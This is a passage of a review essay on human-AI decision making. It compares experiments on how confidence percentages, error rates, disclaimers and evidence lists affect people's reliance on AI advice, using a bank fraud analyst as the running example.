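A display that makes doubt visible may lead people to reject correct advice along with wrong advice, as the analyst did in the earlier example of 100 judgements. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from a language model. Their 400 participants answered two hard five-option reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose at random whether each participant got good or bad advice on a question, so about half of the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong.

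One group of about 100 people read the advice as GPT-4o had written it. The other three groups read it in altered forms:

- **Disclaimer.** A sentence at the end reminded readers to verify the information.
- **Highlighting.** Red or pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote them.
- **Answer left out.** The advice gave the reasoning but not the conclusion, so participants had to work that out.

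The table covers reasoning questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The follow rates come from Bo and colleagues. The last column converts them to d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
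| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The results for highlighting fit the objection best. Participants followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and right advice 14 points less often, and their ability to tell the two apart barely improved. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions tended to reduce over-reliance at the expense of useful reliance. Their evidence is stronger for the reduction in over-reliance. On the reasoning questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer each reduced over-reliance significantly, but the accompanying falls in useful reliance were not significant.

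The jar estimates are better evidence of harm, but that evidence depends on how reliance is defined. If any movement toward the advice counts, leaving the answer out reduced useful reliance from 91% to 67% and over-reliance from 85% to 57%. If only near-complete adoption counts, highlighting reduced useful reliance from 47% to 30% and had no significant effect on over-reliance. Participants who saw highlighted advice still moved toward it but seldom adopted it fully. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so results close to the 5% significance level deserve caution.

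An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong also makes any display that lowers reliance look better than it would with a good classifier. If the changes from highlighting are taken at face value and assumed to occur in a two-class task, then in 100 disagreements with half of the advice wrong, users would reject 9 more wrong recommendations and 7 more right ones, so their accuracy would rise slightly. If 70 of the 100 recommendations were right, users would reject about 5 more wrong ones and 10 more right ones, and their accuracy would fall. A bank could still prefer that outcome if following wrong advice is expensive enough.

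None of the three interventions showed class probabilities. Highlighting comes closest, but it marks individual words, and a model can express a correct answer in words to which it assigned a low probability. Defenders of confidence figures can argue that these vary more usefully from case to case, so reliance should fall mostly where the advice is likely to be wrong. For this to happen, the confidence figures must be accurate and users must respond to them.

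The disclaimer result counts against that reply. The same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so it could not help participants tell which advice was wrong. Yet on the reasoning questions, it was the only intervention that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice (p = .04). Any real benefit must have come from participants checking the advice themselves, and a reminder to check is easier to add than a second probability. However, the improvement did not appear in the jar task, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

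### When less detail works better

Some people may make better decisions if they see no probability at all. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who read simplified versions of real loan applications and approved or denied each one. They earned a $0.10 bonus each time they approved a loan that was repaid on time or denied one that was not. The researchers split them into five groups. One group had no AI signal, one saw the exact score from an AI model trained on repayment data, and the other three learned only whether that score was above a threshold (30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group).

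The specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% did best. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI, so the exact score added only about 2 points over having no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than specialists who saw the exact score. The 50% threshold also beat the 30% and 70% thresholds, so simplicity alone does not explain the result. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that 50% would work best, because someone who relied on the AI alone should approve above that level.

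A less informative signal can help when people misuse the full one. Suppose a specialist should approve every application with more than a 50% chance of repayment, but she is overcautious and insists on 65%. If she sees exact scores, she wrongly denies everyone between 50% and 65%. If she sees only "above 50%", she cannot separate these applicants from those at 90%, and if the group's average chance of repayment is 75%, she approves them all. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that someone who correctly combines the AI's score with her own information does best with the exact score, so a less detailed score helps only people who make mistakes of this kind.

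Coarsening the AI's signal does not always help users in practice. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which online participants checked facts with AI support, and a coarsened signal brought no benefit over the full one. The two teams coarsened their signals differently and studied different people, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

The loan experiment did not test a second confidence figure, so it bears on one only indirectly. A two-class model's predicted class already conveys "above 50%" or "not above 50%". The result therefore supports showing "fraud" with no percentage, and it counts against the first figure as much as the second. Adding "not fraud, 30%" to "fraud, 70%" makes the signal neither finer nor coarser. A second figure could do harm only if people find two numbers harder to use than one, which this experiment did not examine.

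The setting also favoured following the AI. The specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so on average they could not improve on its recommendations, and a display that made them hesitate would have tended to lower their accuracy. A fraud analyst who has just phoned the customer may know something the model doesn't. What she heard may justify overruling the model when its confidence is 55% but not when it is 95%, and she can't tell these cases apart if the screen shows only "fraud".

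## The case for giving reasons or error rates for both sides instead

An analyst who reads "not fraud, 30%" still doesn't know why the classifier assigned that probability, or what she could check to resolve the uncertainty. Some researchers would therefore replace the second probability with evidence for and against each class, or with the model's error rates, from which she can work out how much a warning should change her mind. Both take more effort to use than a second percentage, so their value depends on whether people make that effort.

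### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always says what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind and gives evidence for and against it, but never offers an answer. In a poll at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Miller thinks most decision aids work like Bluster. He proposes "evaluative AI", which, like Prudence, gives evidence for and against each option without necessarily recommending one. The user chooses which options to examine.

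He bases the idea on research into how experts decide. They tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence on each. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

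His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against.

Miller is wary of showing a probability for every option because he thinks people may fixate on the most likely one, as they do on a recommendation. He suggests that a tool could highlight the likely options and perhaps withhold the probabilities. But highlighting can't replace the probabilities in a two-class task. Highlighting one class amounts to a recommendation, and highlighting both leaves the analyst with only the evidence to choose between them.

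Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach demands more thought. He recommends it for important decisions that come up rarely enough for people to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A doctor examining a puzzling lesion may have time to weigh the evidence, but an analyst with hundreds of payments to review probably does not.

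### What evidence adds to a probability

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a working tool with a measure called weight of evidence. For a feature *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight is evidence for the hypothesis and a negative weight is evidence against it. If the features are independent within each class, as the tool assumes, adding their weights to the log of the prior odds gives the log of the final odds.

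Suppose half of the payments that reach an analyst are fraudulent, so the prior odds are even. One payment went to a foreign merchant, which is 7 times as common in fraud, but the customer bought a plane ticket the week before, which is 3 times as common in honest payments. Taking natural logarithms of these ratios gives weights of +1.95 and −1.10, which add up to 0.85, or a 70% chance of fraud. Another payment's only notable feature is an odd time of day, which is about 2.3 times as common in fraud. Its weight is also about 0.85, so the chance of fraud is again about 70%.

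A both-class display shows "fraud 70%, not fraud 30%" for each payment, so the analyst can't tell from the percentages how the two cases differ. A list of evidence shows her that the customer's travel ticket may innocently explain the first payment, and she can check whether the ticket was for the merchant's country. For the second payment, the list gives her little to go on, and she may need to phone the customer.

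With two classes, though, one list of reasons is enough. Anything that counts for "fraud" counts equally against "not fraud", so a second list would repeat the first with the signs reversed and be as redundant as the second percentage. Separate lists carry more information when there are three or more classes, because evidence against one class may favour any of the others.

### Two tests of evaluative AI

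Le and colleagues tested the tool on 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. Each participant saw 12 houses, each described by six features, such as age and location. The model's prediction was wrong for six of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not which price category it referred to. The third group saw evidence for and against all three categories, without the prediction.

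| What participants saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.12 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.61 |

Le and colleagues report these percentages as over-reliance and under-reliance, although two of the groups never saw the predictions they agreed or disagreed with. The last column converts these averages to d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong.

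Hiding the prediction was enough to produce the drop in over-reliance. Agreement with wrong predictions fell just as far when people saw evidence for one unnamed price as when they saw evidence for all three. The fuller evidence did help people reach the model's answer when it was right, since they disagreed with 24% of right predictions instead of 41%. The d′ values suggest better discrimination, not just greater caution. No group saw a recommendation together with evidence for every price, so the experiment can't show whether the fuller evidence would help someone who also sees the model's answer.

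Decisions improved only slightly. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices, and Le and colleagues calculated a Brier score from their answers. This is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. The group with evidence for all prices scored 0.27, significantly better than the groups with the prediction (0.29) and with a hidden prediction (0.30). But someone who gave every chosen answer 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all three groups.

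Hiding predictions also does less harm to accuracy when half of them are wrong. Suppose the model were right for 90 houses out of 100, and people agreed with right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the experiment. The group that saw the prediction would agree with 74 right predictions and disagree with 3 wrong ones. The group that saw evidence for all prices would agree with 68 and disagree with 5. Even if every disagreement with a wrong prediction led to the correct price, the second group would be less accurate, at 73% against 77%. The second group would be more accurate only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time.

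A separate group of 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those shown evidence for all prices used the model's evidence more than the others did, and some noticed when it was about equally strong for two prices. But the evidence came from the same model as the predictions and could be wrong in the same way. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported "medium", and everyone who saw it chose "medium".

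Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He knew of only three earlier studies that applied Miller's framework directly, and only Le and colleagues had tested it on people. (One of the others, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), presents a tool that shows evidence for and against skin-cancer diagnoses.) His 375 participants estimated the probability that a person earned more than the median income. He divided them into five groups:

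| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| The model's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly, but with only four cases per person they are noisy, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Le and colleagues found. The results don't support the view that evidence improves decisions, though they don't show that it makes them worse. This experiment is also the more relevant of the two because one group saw a probability. That group had the best average score and took no longer than people without AI. Kornowicz did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from his data whether evidence reduced over-reliance.

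In the evaluative AI group, 57 of the 91 participants opened the evidence in every round. Most people who opened both lists did so within a few seconds, which looks more like clicking through than testing a hypothesis. When participants described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one characteristic of the person they were judging, such as age or education, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suspects that people with any kind of AI support left some of the thinking to it, which Miller's approach should prevent.

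The two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Features of each case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Model right | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Form of evidence | Charts | Charts and text |
| Access to evidence | Some on screen from the start | On request |

Kornowicz also considers his task more objective and paid more per case to raise the stakes. He added text because people in a pretest had trouble with charts alone. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear why their results differed. The number of answers and the model's accuracy are plausible causes. Comparing evidence across options helps less when there are only two, and withholding advice does more harm when most of it is right. Both points count against evaluative AI for a fraud analyst with a good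 classifier.

### Arguments against the model's answer

Designers can also keep the recommendation and add reasons for the alternative. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on beer and book reviews, which participants judged as positive or negative, and on questions from the US law school admission test. Every group with AI support saw the model's answer and its confidence in it. Some groups saw nothing else, some also saw reasons for the predicted class, and others saw reasons for the top two classes. For reviews, the reasons were highlighted words or phrases.

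In a pilot with beer reviews, reasons for the predicted class made people slightly more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Giving reasons for both classes weakened both effects. This led Bansal and colleagues to adaptive explanations, which give reasons for the top two classes only when the model's confidence is low. In one example, the model wrongly called a book review positive with 62.7% confidence, and the screen highlighted both the most positive sentence and the most negative one.

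As intended, when confidence was low, participants who saw the adaptive version agreed with the model less often than those who saw reasons only for its answer. But their decisions were not significantly more accurate, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, people who saw only the answer and its confidence were already right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model.

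The choice of reviews helps explain why more doubt did not lead to more correct answers. Bansal and colleagues counted confidence below about 89% as low, and the model was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that range. Rejecting more of these answers at random would have been a mistake 72% of the time. To become more accurate, participants had to recognize which seven answers were wrong, and highlighting a sentence for each side may not have helped them do that.

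Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, took the arguments against the main model's answer from a second model. Their 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake, and the main model was wrong about eight of them. One group saw the main model's prediction and reasons. Another group also saw the opposite prediction, attributed to another model, and that model's reasons.

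People who saw the second model's answer followed wrong predictions significantly less often, and their accuracy did not fall significantly. In a two-class task, unchanged accuracy means people rejected one extra right prediction for every extra wrong one. If a participant stopped following two of the eight wrong predictions and two of the 12 right ones, her over-reliance would fall by 25 percentage points and her under-reliance would rise by 17.

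Another group saw the words that the main model counted as evidence for "real" and for "fake", marked in different colours. These participants followed wrong predictions significantly more often than those who saw the second model. Since both groups saw reasons for both sides, reasons alone can't explain the difference. People may have responded to the statement that another model disagreed. Reingold and colleagues could not test this because they had no group that saw the opposite prediction without reasons.

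The choice of reviews also favoured the second model. The study used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, about 10% of the test set, and selected them to include similar numbers of right and wrong predictions by the main model. In ordinary use, when two models disagree about a two-class case, the less accurate one is wrong more than half the time. The main model was 87% accurate and the second 79%, so a user who sided with the second model whenever they disagreed would lose accuracy.

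All of these reasons carry a risk that a probability doesn't, because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). An analyst given reasons for both answers could end up weighing two convincing explanations that have little to do with the model's output. Sun's thesis also includes work on explaining where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. If such explanations were clear and faithful to the model, they could help a fraud analyst who sees "fraud 50%, not fraud 50%", because conflicting evidence calls for a different response than a payment unlike anything in the training data.

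### Working out what a warning means

Error rates avoid the problem of misleading reasons because a bank can measure them by comparing the model's past predictions with what happened. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that users need error rates to avoid base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case by the evidence about it and ignore how common the outcome is. On their account, an analyst who hears that a model catches 90% of frauds may think a warning is 90% likely to be right, even if fraud is rare.

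Two error rates describe how well a model separates the classes. Recall is the share of frauds that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest payments that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the analyst's estimate of the chance of fraud before she sees a warning, Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{\text{recall} \times p}{\text{recall} \times p + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-p)}$$

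With a prior of 10%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, this is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.27} \approx 33\%$$

Out of 1,000 such payments, 100 are fraudulent and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 honest ones, so only a third of its 270 warnings are right. The prior makes a large difference:

| Estimate before the model's output | Chance of fraud after a warning | Chance of fraud without a warning |
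|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 33% | 1% |
| 20% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that does this calculation. The user first studies the case, names the more likely class and estimates its probability. The screen then shows the model's prediction with its recall and false positive rate. Finally, it shows the combined probability and a slider for seeing how a different prior would change the result. The paper describes a prototype but no test of it.

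The calculation assumes that the user's estimate and the model's output are separate evidence. In the proposed interface they often wouldn't be, because the user sets her prior after reading details that the model may also use. Suppose an analyst starts with a base rate of 2% and raises her estimate to 10% because the merchant is foreign. If the model flags the payment for the same reason, the warning adds nothing and the chance of fraud is still 10%, but the interface would show 33%. To avoid this double counting, she would have to start from the base rate and add only information that the model lacks, such as what the customer told her on the phone.

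The formula also gives the same result for every warning, whether the model's confidence is 55% or 97%. Calibrated confidence distinguishes these cases and already accounts for the base rate, so an analyst who lowered it because fraud is rare would count the base rate twice. The formula is therefore most useful when a tool shows only the predicted class. It could also help when the base rate has changed since the bank last checked the model's calibration.

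### Adding recall rates to confidence

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, tested whether error rates help people who already see the model's confidence. The abstract reports 120 participants, but the methods section reports 112. For each of 16 people, participants predicted whether the person earned more than $100,000 a year, saw the model's output and answered again. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence in that prediction, a third saw both of these and the model's recall for each class, and a fourth saw all of this and explanations of which features mattered.

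Final answers were significantly more accurate than first answers in the groups that saw only the prediction or the prediction with its confidence. The improvement was not significant in the two groups that saw recall rates, but these participants had given better first answers and had less room to improve. The explanations helped people understand the model. For example, 64% of the group that saw them could identify the feature that mattered most to one prediction, while nobody in the other groups could.

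Recall rates seem to have made people respond less to the model's confidence. Participants who saw the confidence without recall rates rated their own reliance about 19% higher when the model was confident than when it was not, and their trust about 10% higher. In the group that saw recall rates but no explanations, neither rating changed noticeably with confidence. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people had learned that high confidence does not guarantee high accuracy. That lesson would be sensible if the confidence figures were unreliable, but if they were accurate, the recall rates weakened trust calibration. In the group that saw both recall rates and explanations, reliance varied little with the model's confidence, but trust was about 12% higher when the model was confident.

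Whether participants switched also depended on which class the model predicted. The figures below are for cases that the researchers chose to make participants unsure and where the model was confident.

| What participants saw | Switched to "less than $100,000" | Switched to "more than $100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 60% | 57% |
| Prediction, confidence and recall rates | 89% | 41% |

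Papantonis and Belle did not test these differences for statistical significance. They attribute the differences to the recall rates, which were 91% for people who earned less than $100,000 and much lower for those who earned more. But across all cases, when participants switched answers, their new answer was right 58% of the time if they had seen recall rates and 67% if they had not.

The recall rates may have led them astray. Recall is the share of people in a class whom the model identifies, and someone deciding whether to follow a prediction needs a different figure, precision, which is the share of such predictions that are right. Half of the people in the task earned more than $100,000, and the model was right about 75% of the cases from which the researchers drew them. If the 91% recall also held for these cases, recall for the higher earners must have been about 59%. For 200 people,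 that gives:

| | Model predicts less | Model predicts more |
|---|---|---|
| Earns less (100 people) | 91 | 9 |
| Earns more (100 people) | 41 | 59 |
| Precision | 69% | 87% |

On these assumptions, "more than $100,000" was the safer prediction to follow, even though its class had the lower recall. Participants who saw the recall rates instead favoured "less than $100,000". Showing the precision of each prediction would have spared them from having to convert recall into precision, as long as the designers measured precision on a similar mix of cases.

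## Does confidence in the predicted class alone already calibrate trust?

The benefit of showing confidence in both classes is whatever it adds to showing confidence in the predicted class alone. If analysts already follow "fraud, 70%" less often than "fraud, 95%", a both-class display has to improve on that. If they ignore the first figure, there is more room for improvement but less reason to expect them to notice a second. Several experiments have varied or removed the first figure, but none of them tested adding the second. They show how well the first figure calibrates trust by itself and how much that depends on its accuracy.

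### Trust that rises with confidence

Zhang and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in 2020. The 72 participants in their income task saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. For each case, they answered, saw the model's output and then chose between their answer and the model's. They then learned the correct answer, and gained 5 cents if their final answer was correct or lost 2 cents if it was wrong.

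Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as a number of times out of 10. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's accuracy. They also drew 8 of each person's 40 cases from each 10-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence predictions were much more common than in ordinary use.

Participants who saw no confidence figure switched to the model's answer about equally often however confident the model was. Those who saw it switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. In half of the groups, participants decided whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. The pattern was the same, so the confidence figure affected people even when they did not know which class it referred to. Nine more people saw, instead of a confidence figure,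 a chart of how each fact had contributed to the prediction, and they showed no such pattern.

This is the kind of trust calibration that matters for a decision aid, and showing confidence in only the predicted class produced it in a two-class task. Each of the eight groups had only nine people, but each person made 40 decisions, and the difference between high and low confidence was significant (p < .001).

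Final answers were no more accurate, however. The model was right in 75% of the cases and participants alone in 65%. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for participants, and the average participant was less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Suppose the model is right in 55 of 100 low-confidence cases and a participant in 52. Keeping her own answers would give her three fewer correct answers than always switching to the model's, even though the model is close to guessing. At high confidence, switching helps much more, but she and the model seldom disagree, so her extra trust changes few answers.

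Showing confidence in both classes would have faced the same limit. If "more than $50,000: 55%, less: 45%" had persuaded people to reject more of the doubtful predictions, their accuracy would probably have fallen slightly. Better trust calibration can raise accuracy only if users are right in some of the cases where the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants this advantage by hiding marital status from the model and telling them so, but the model's accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83%, a smaller advantage than a fraud analyst has from being able to phone the customer.

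### Percentages and frequencies

Most one-class displays give confidence as a percentage, but it can also be given as a frequency, such as "correct 7 times out of 10". Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether the format matters. They randomly assigned each of 50 participants, mostly young and well educated, to one of four displays. Participants judged whether 15 photographs of skin lesions showed cancer or a benign mole. For each photograph, they answered, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, rating their own confidence from 0 to 100 both times. The AI was right about 12 of the 15 lesions, and participants received no feedback.

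| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| No confidence | Benign |
| Raw percentage | Benign, confidence 82 |
| Calibrated percentage | Benign, confidence 72 |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign |

The raw percentage is the neural network's output, and the calibrated percentage is a corrected version of it. On the 15 lesions, the correction lowered the average confidence from 88% to 80%, which was the AI's accuracy.

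People who saw frequencies switched more often when the model was more confident (p < .001). In the other three groups, including both that saw percentages, switching had no detectable relation to the model's confidence. Frequencies also reduced false reassurance. When participants' first answer matched a wrong prediction, those who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident in their mistake and those who saw raw percentages became 10 points more confident, while those who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less confident.

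This result fits with that of Zhang and colleagues, who also used frequencies. But the frequency display differed from the percentages in content as well as format. It contained two numbers, neither of which was the confidence in cancer, and a hurried reader could misread the 51 as the chance that the lesion was benign. Participants did not report understanding the frequencies better than the percentages. A plainer sentence such as "right 72 times out of 100" might have worked better or worse.

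No format reduced over-reliance. The table counts cases in which the AI was wrong and the participant's first answer was right.

| Display | Switched to the wrong advice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 | 57% |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = .72). In their discussion, Cao and colleagues report that participants switched to wrong advice 73% of the time, but these counts add up to 46 of 86, or 53%. The higher figure fits a broader measure, the share of all wrong predictions that participants ended up agreeing with, including cases where they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

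Overall, participants who disagreed with the AI were no more likely to switch to its answer when it was right than when it was wrong. They disagreed 375 times and switched 200 times. Subtracting the table's wrong-advice cases (46 switches in 86 disagreements, or 53%) leaves 154 switches in 289 disagreements when the advice was right, also 53%.

The model's three errors mostly explain how people in the frequency group could respond to its confidence and still accept so much wrong advice.

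| Wrong prediction | Raw confidence | Participants who first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 94% | 43 of 50 |
| Cancer | 82% | 37 of 50 |
| Benign | 64% | 6 of 50 |

Half of the 86 opportunities to switch to wrong advice came from a prediction with 94% confidence. A participant who trusted the model more when the display showed higher confidence would have switched in many of these cases. A display that accurately reports the model's confidence, with one figure or two, can't warn people about an error the model makes with high confidence. The one error made with low confidence could have shown a benefit, but 44 of the 50 participants had already made the same error themselves, which left only 6 opportunities to switch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that confidence displays generally fail to reduce over-reliance.

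The study is also weak evidence that people ignore percentages, since each group had only about 12 people. In a separate analysis that adjusted for age, first answers and other factors, the odds of switching were about four times as high with calibrated percentages as with no confidence shown. That estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 14), and the effect of the display as a whole was not significant. If the percentages did anything, they seem to have made people follow the AI more.

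Some of the apparent under-reliance may have been sensible. Participants initially answered "cancer" 59% of the time, although only 3 of the 15 lesions were cancerous, and they were less willing to switch from "cancer" to "benign" than the reverse. Cao and colleagues suspect that participants feared missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm. A confidence of 72% in "benign", if accurate, still leaves a 28% chance of cancer. That would justify a referral if a missed cancer did four times as much harm as a needless referral, but in the experiment, answering "cancer" counted as a mistake whenever the lesion was benign.

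### When the stated confidence is wrong

Confidence percentages clearly affected people in the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues. The three advisers were all 70% accurate, but their average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. The screen showed confidence as a percentage, with a pointer on a coloured bar. After a practice round of ten photographs, participants judged which of three cities each of 30 photographs showed.

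| | Unconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Switched to right advice | 17% | 27% | 27% |
| Gain in accuracy over first answers (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The first row is what Li and colleagues call misuse. The second row is 100% minus their disuse rate, which was 83% for the unconfident adviser and 73% for the other two. The switching rates look low because they seem to include cases where the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to switch.

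Overstating confidence by 10 points made participants switch to wrong advice far more often, but did not make them switch to right advice more often. Understating it by the same amount made them switch to right advice less often, but did not make them switch to wrong advice less often. Each error lowered participants' accuracy by around 5 points. An error of this size is easy to overlook in a real system, and is close to the average gap of 8 points between the raw and calibrated percentages in the skin-lesion experiment. Cao and colleagues found no effect of that gap, but Li and colleagues had more than three times as many people in each group and twice as many cases per person.

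Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI adviser recognized it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the unconfident adviser recognized it as unconfident. Most people in both groups thought the stated confidence was about right. This is unsurprising because they received no feedback and could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses. Even with feedback, ten practice cases would be too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%, because the expected difference is one photograph.

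Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people and told each one before the practice round whether their AI adviser was overconfident, unconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned after each practice photograph whether their answer was correct, and at the end of the round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated adviser now recognized the miscalibration.

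The warning did little to improve their decisions. With the overconfident adviser, switching to wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, but switching to right advice also fell, from 27% to 20%, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly. With the unconfident adviser, none of these measures changed significantly. People could have subtracted 10 points from the overconfident adviser's confidence figures or added 10 to the unconfident adviser's. Instead, they lost trust in the predictions too, although these were as accurate as before. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident adviser's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4. A bank with an overconfident fraud model should therefore correct its confidence figures rather than just warn users that they are too high.

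Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report an even larger effect of misleading confidence. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. A scripted "AI" then suggested an answer and described itself in words as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Its suggestions were right for half of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone.

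The researchers called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. Calibrated suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points and miscalibrated ones by 2. Participants readily accepted wrong answers given with high confidence and usually kept their own answers when the AI gave the right one with low confidence. They also rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether a suggestion was calibrated made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

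The 18-point gap does not measure what a designer would gain by calibrating a model. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, but Fregosi and colleagues applied the word to single ones. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, 10 of them will be wrong. Those 10 are miscalibrated by their definition, and further calibration cannot remove them. The two kinds of suggestion also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the gap.

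The experiment does show how much depends on the order of the confidence levels. Suppose a fraud model states 80% when it is usually right and 60% when it is often wrong. If the bank's software adds 10 points to both figures, the analyst sees 90% and 70%. Both are too high, but she can still tell which prediction deserves more trust. If the software instead swaps the original figures, she is led to trust the worse predictions more. The miscalibrated suggestions in the puzzle experiment had this second fault, since the wrong answers came with more confidence than the right ones. Engineers can correct inflated figures by rescaling the model's output, as Cao and colleagues did, but they can't correct a wrong order with rescaling that keeps the order of the predictions.

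### When overstated confidence helps

Overstated confidence has also improved people's decisions, which is surprising if it makes them accept errors. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used four two-class tasks in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants chose which of two periods a painting came from or which of two cities a photograph showed, judged whether an online comment was sarcastic, or judged a person's income from census data. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale with one class at each end, and the advice then appeared as a marker on the same scale. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

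In a first round of data collection, people changed their answer by at least a small amount in only about half of the cases. The researchers used these data to train a model that predicted whether someone would respond to the advice and how far she would move. They then looked for the change in stated confidence that would make the simulated person's final answer as good as possible. If *p* is the original confidence in the recommended class and *q* is the confidence shown, the change has the form

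$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

The number α controls how fast the stated confidence rises with the original, and β raises the whole scale. As long as α is positive, the order of the predictions stays the same, and the recommended class never changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, the result is

| Original confidence | Confidence shown |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 80% |
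| 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 96% |

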